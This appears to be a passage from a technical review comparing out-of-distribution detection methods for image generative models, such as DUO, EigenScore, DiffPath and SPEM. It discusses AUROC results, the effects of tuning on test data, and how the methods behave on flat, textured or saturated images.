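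| Score | CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, faces OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 OOD | SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 OOD | SVHN familiar, faces OOD | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| Complexity-corrected likelihood | 0.540 | 0.583 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.576 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.817 |
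| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.885 | 0.554 | 0.919 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

The likelihood results in this table are hard to reconcile with those of Bomatter and colleagues. Their flow-matching models scored 0.105 and 0.980 on the first and fourth pairs, while the diffusion likelihood here scored 0.545 and 0.635. The models and the ways of computing likelihood differ, so these figures do not show how much DUO would improve on a carefully computed density.

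DiffPath probably scored 0.328 because Javid and colleagues ran it with a single diffusion model trained on celebrity faces, and in that pair the faces were the OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, it scored 0.993 against TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs that had to be shrunk, but only 0.554 against CIFAR-100, which is already the right size. The 0.993 may have come from detecting traces of the resizing, as Bomatter and colleagues found with another diffusion-based detector.

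DUO also takes only 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore on the same hardware. But it remains unreliable when the familiar images are varied. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, its AUROC was 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against faces. Reconstruction error alone would have scored 0.697 against the faces, so using rotated and flipped images to choose γ worked poorly there. Each test used 500 familiar and 500 OOD images, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017. EigenScore scored 0.642 against CIFAR-10, so DUO's lead of 0.015 there could be due to chance.

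### Tuning on the test

Javid and colleagues tested how tuning DUO on known OOD images affects its performance. They chose the layer and noise levels using one extra dataset, CIFAR-10 for the face model and celebrity faces for the other three models. This raised the average AUROC over the 12 pairs from 0.897 to 0.920.

All of that gain came from pairs with the kind of OOD images used for tuning. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, the AUROC for detecting faces rose from 0.544 to 0.769. On the eight pairs with other OOD images, the average AUROC fell by about 0.002. A detector tuned on one kind of OOD image can do much better on that kind without improving on any other.

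Kim and Yoon's choices for SPEM carry a milder risk of the same kind. They picked a noise strength of 0.4 from a range in which the AUROC on the test pairs hardly changed, so that choice cannot have helped much. The choice of classifier mattered more. For flows trained on clothing, SPEM's AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152. They chose ResNet-152 after comparing all three on the test pairs, where it generally did best.

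### Blank, textured and saturated images

Most of these tests use ordinary datasets, which contain few of the strange images to which models assign the highest likelihood. The exception is textures, which DUO detected with an AUROC of 0.947 when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset, 0.832 for CIFAR-100 and 0.813 for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

Flat images could be harder for DUO to detect than images of house numbers. A network can restore a flat image almost perfectly, and in DUO a very small reconstruction error counts as evidence that an image is familiar. Detection would therefore depend on the sensitivity signal, which has about four times the weight of reconstruction error in the CIFAR-10 model but about the same weight in the face model. By contrast, the complexity-corrected score detected flat-colour images perfectly in Serrà and colleagues' tests.

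Neither Javid and colleagues nor Kim and Yoon test blurred colour photographs or the oversaturated images that energy-based models produce. SPEM's performance on such images would depend on how similar they are to the CIFAR-10 images according to its classifier, which was trained on ordinary photographs. A blurred or oversaturated picture of a dog could still resemble the dogs in CIFAR-10 so closely that SPEM would add little noise to it, and the flow would then score it almost as it scores any other image.
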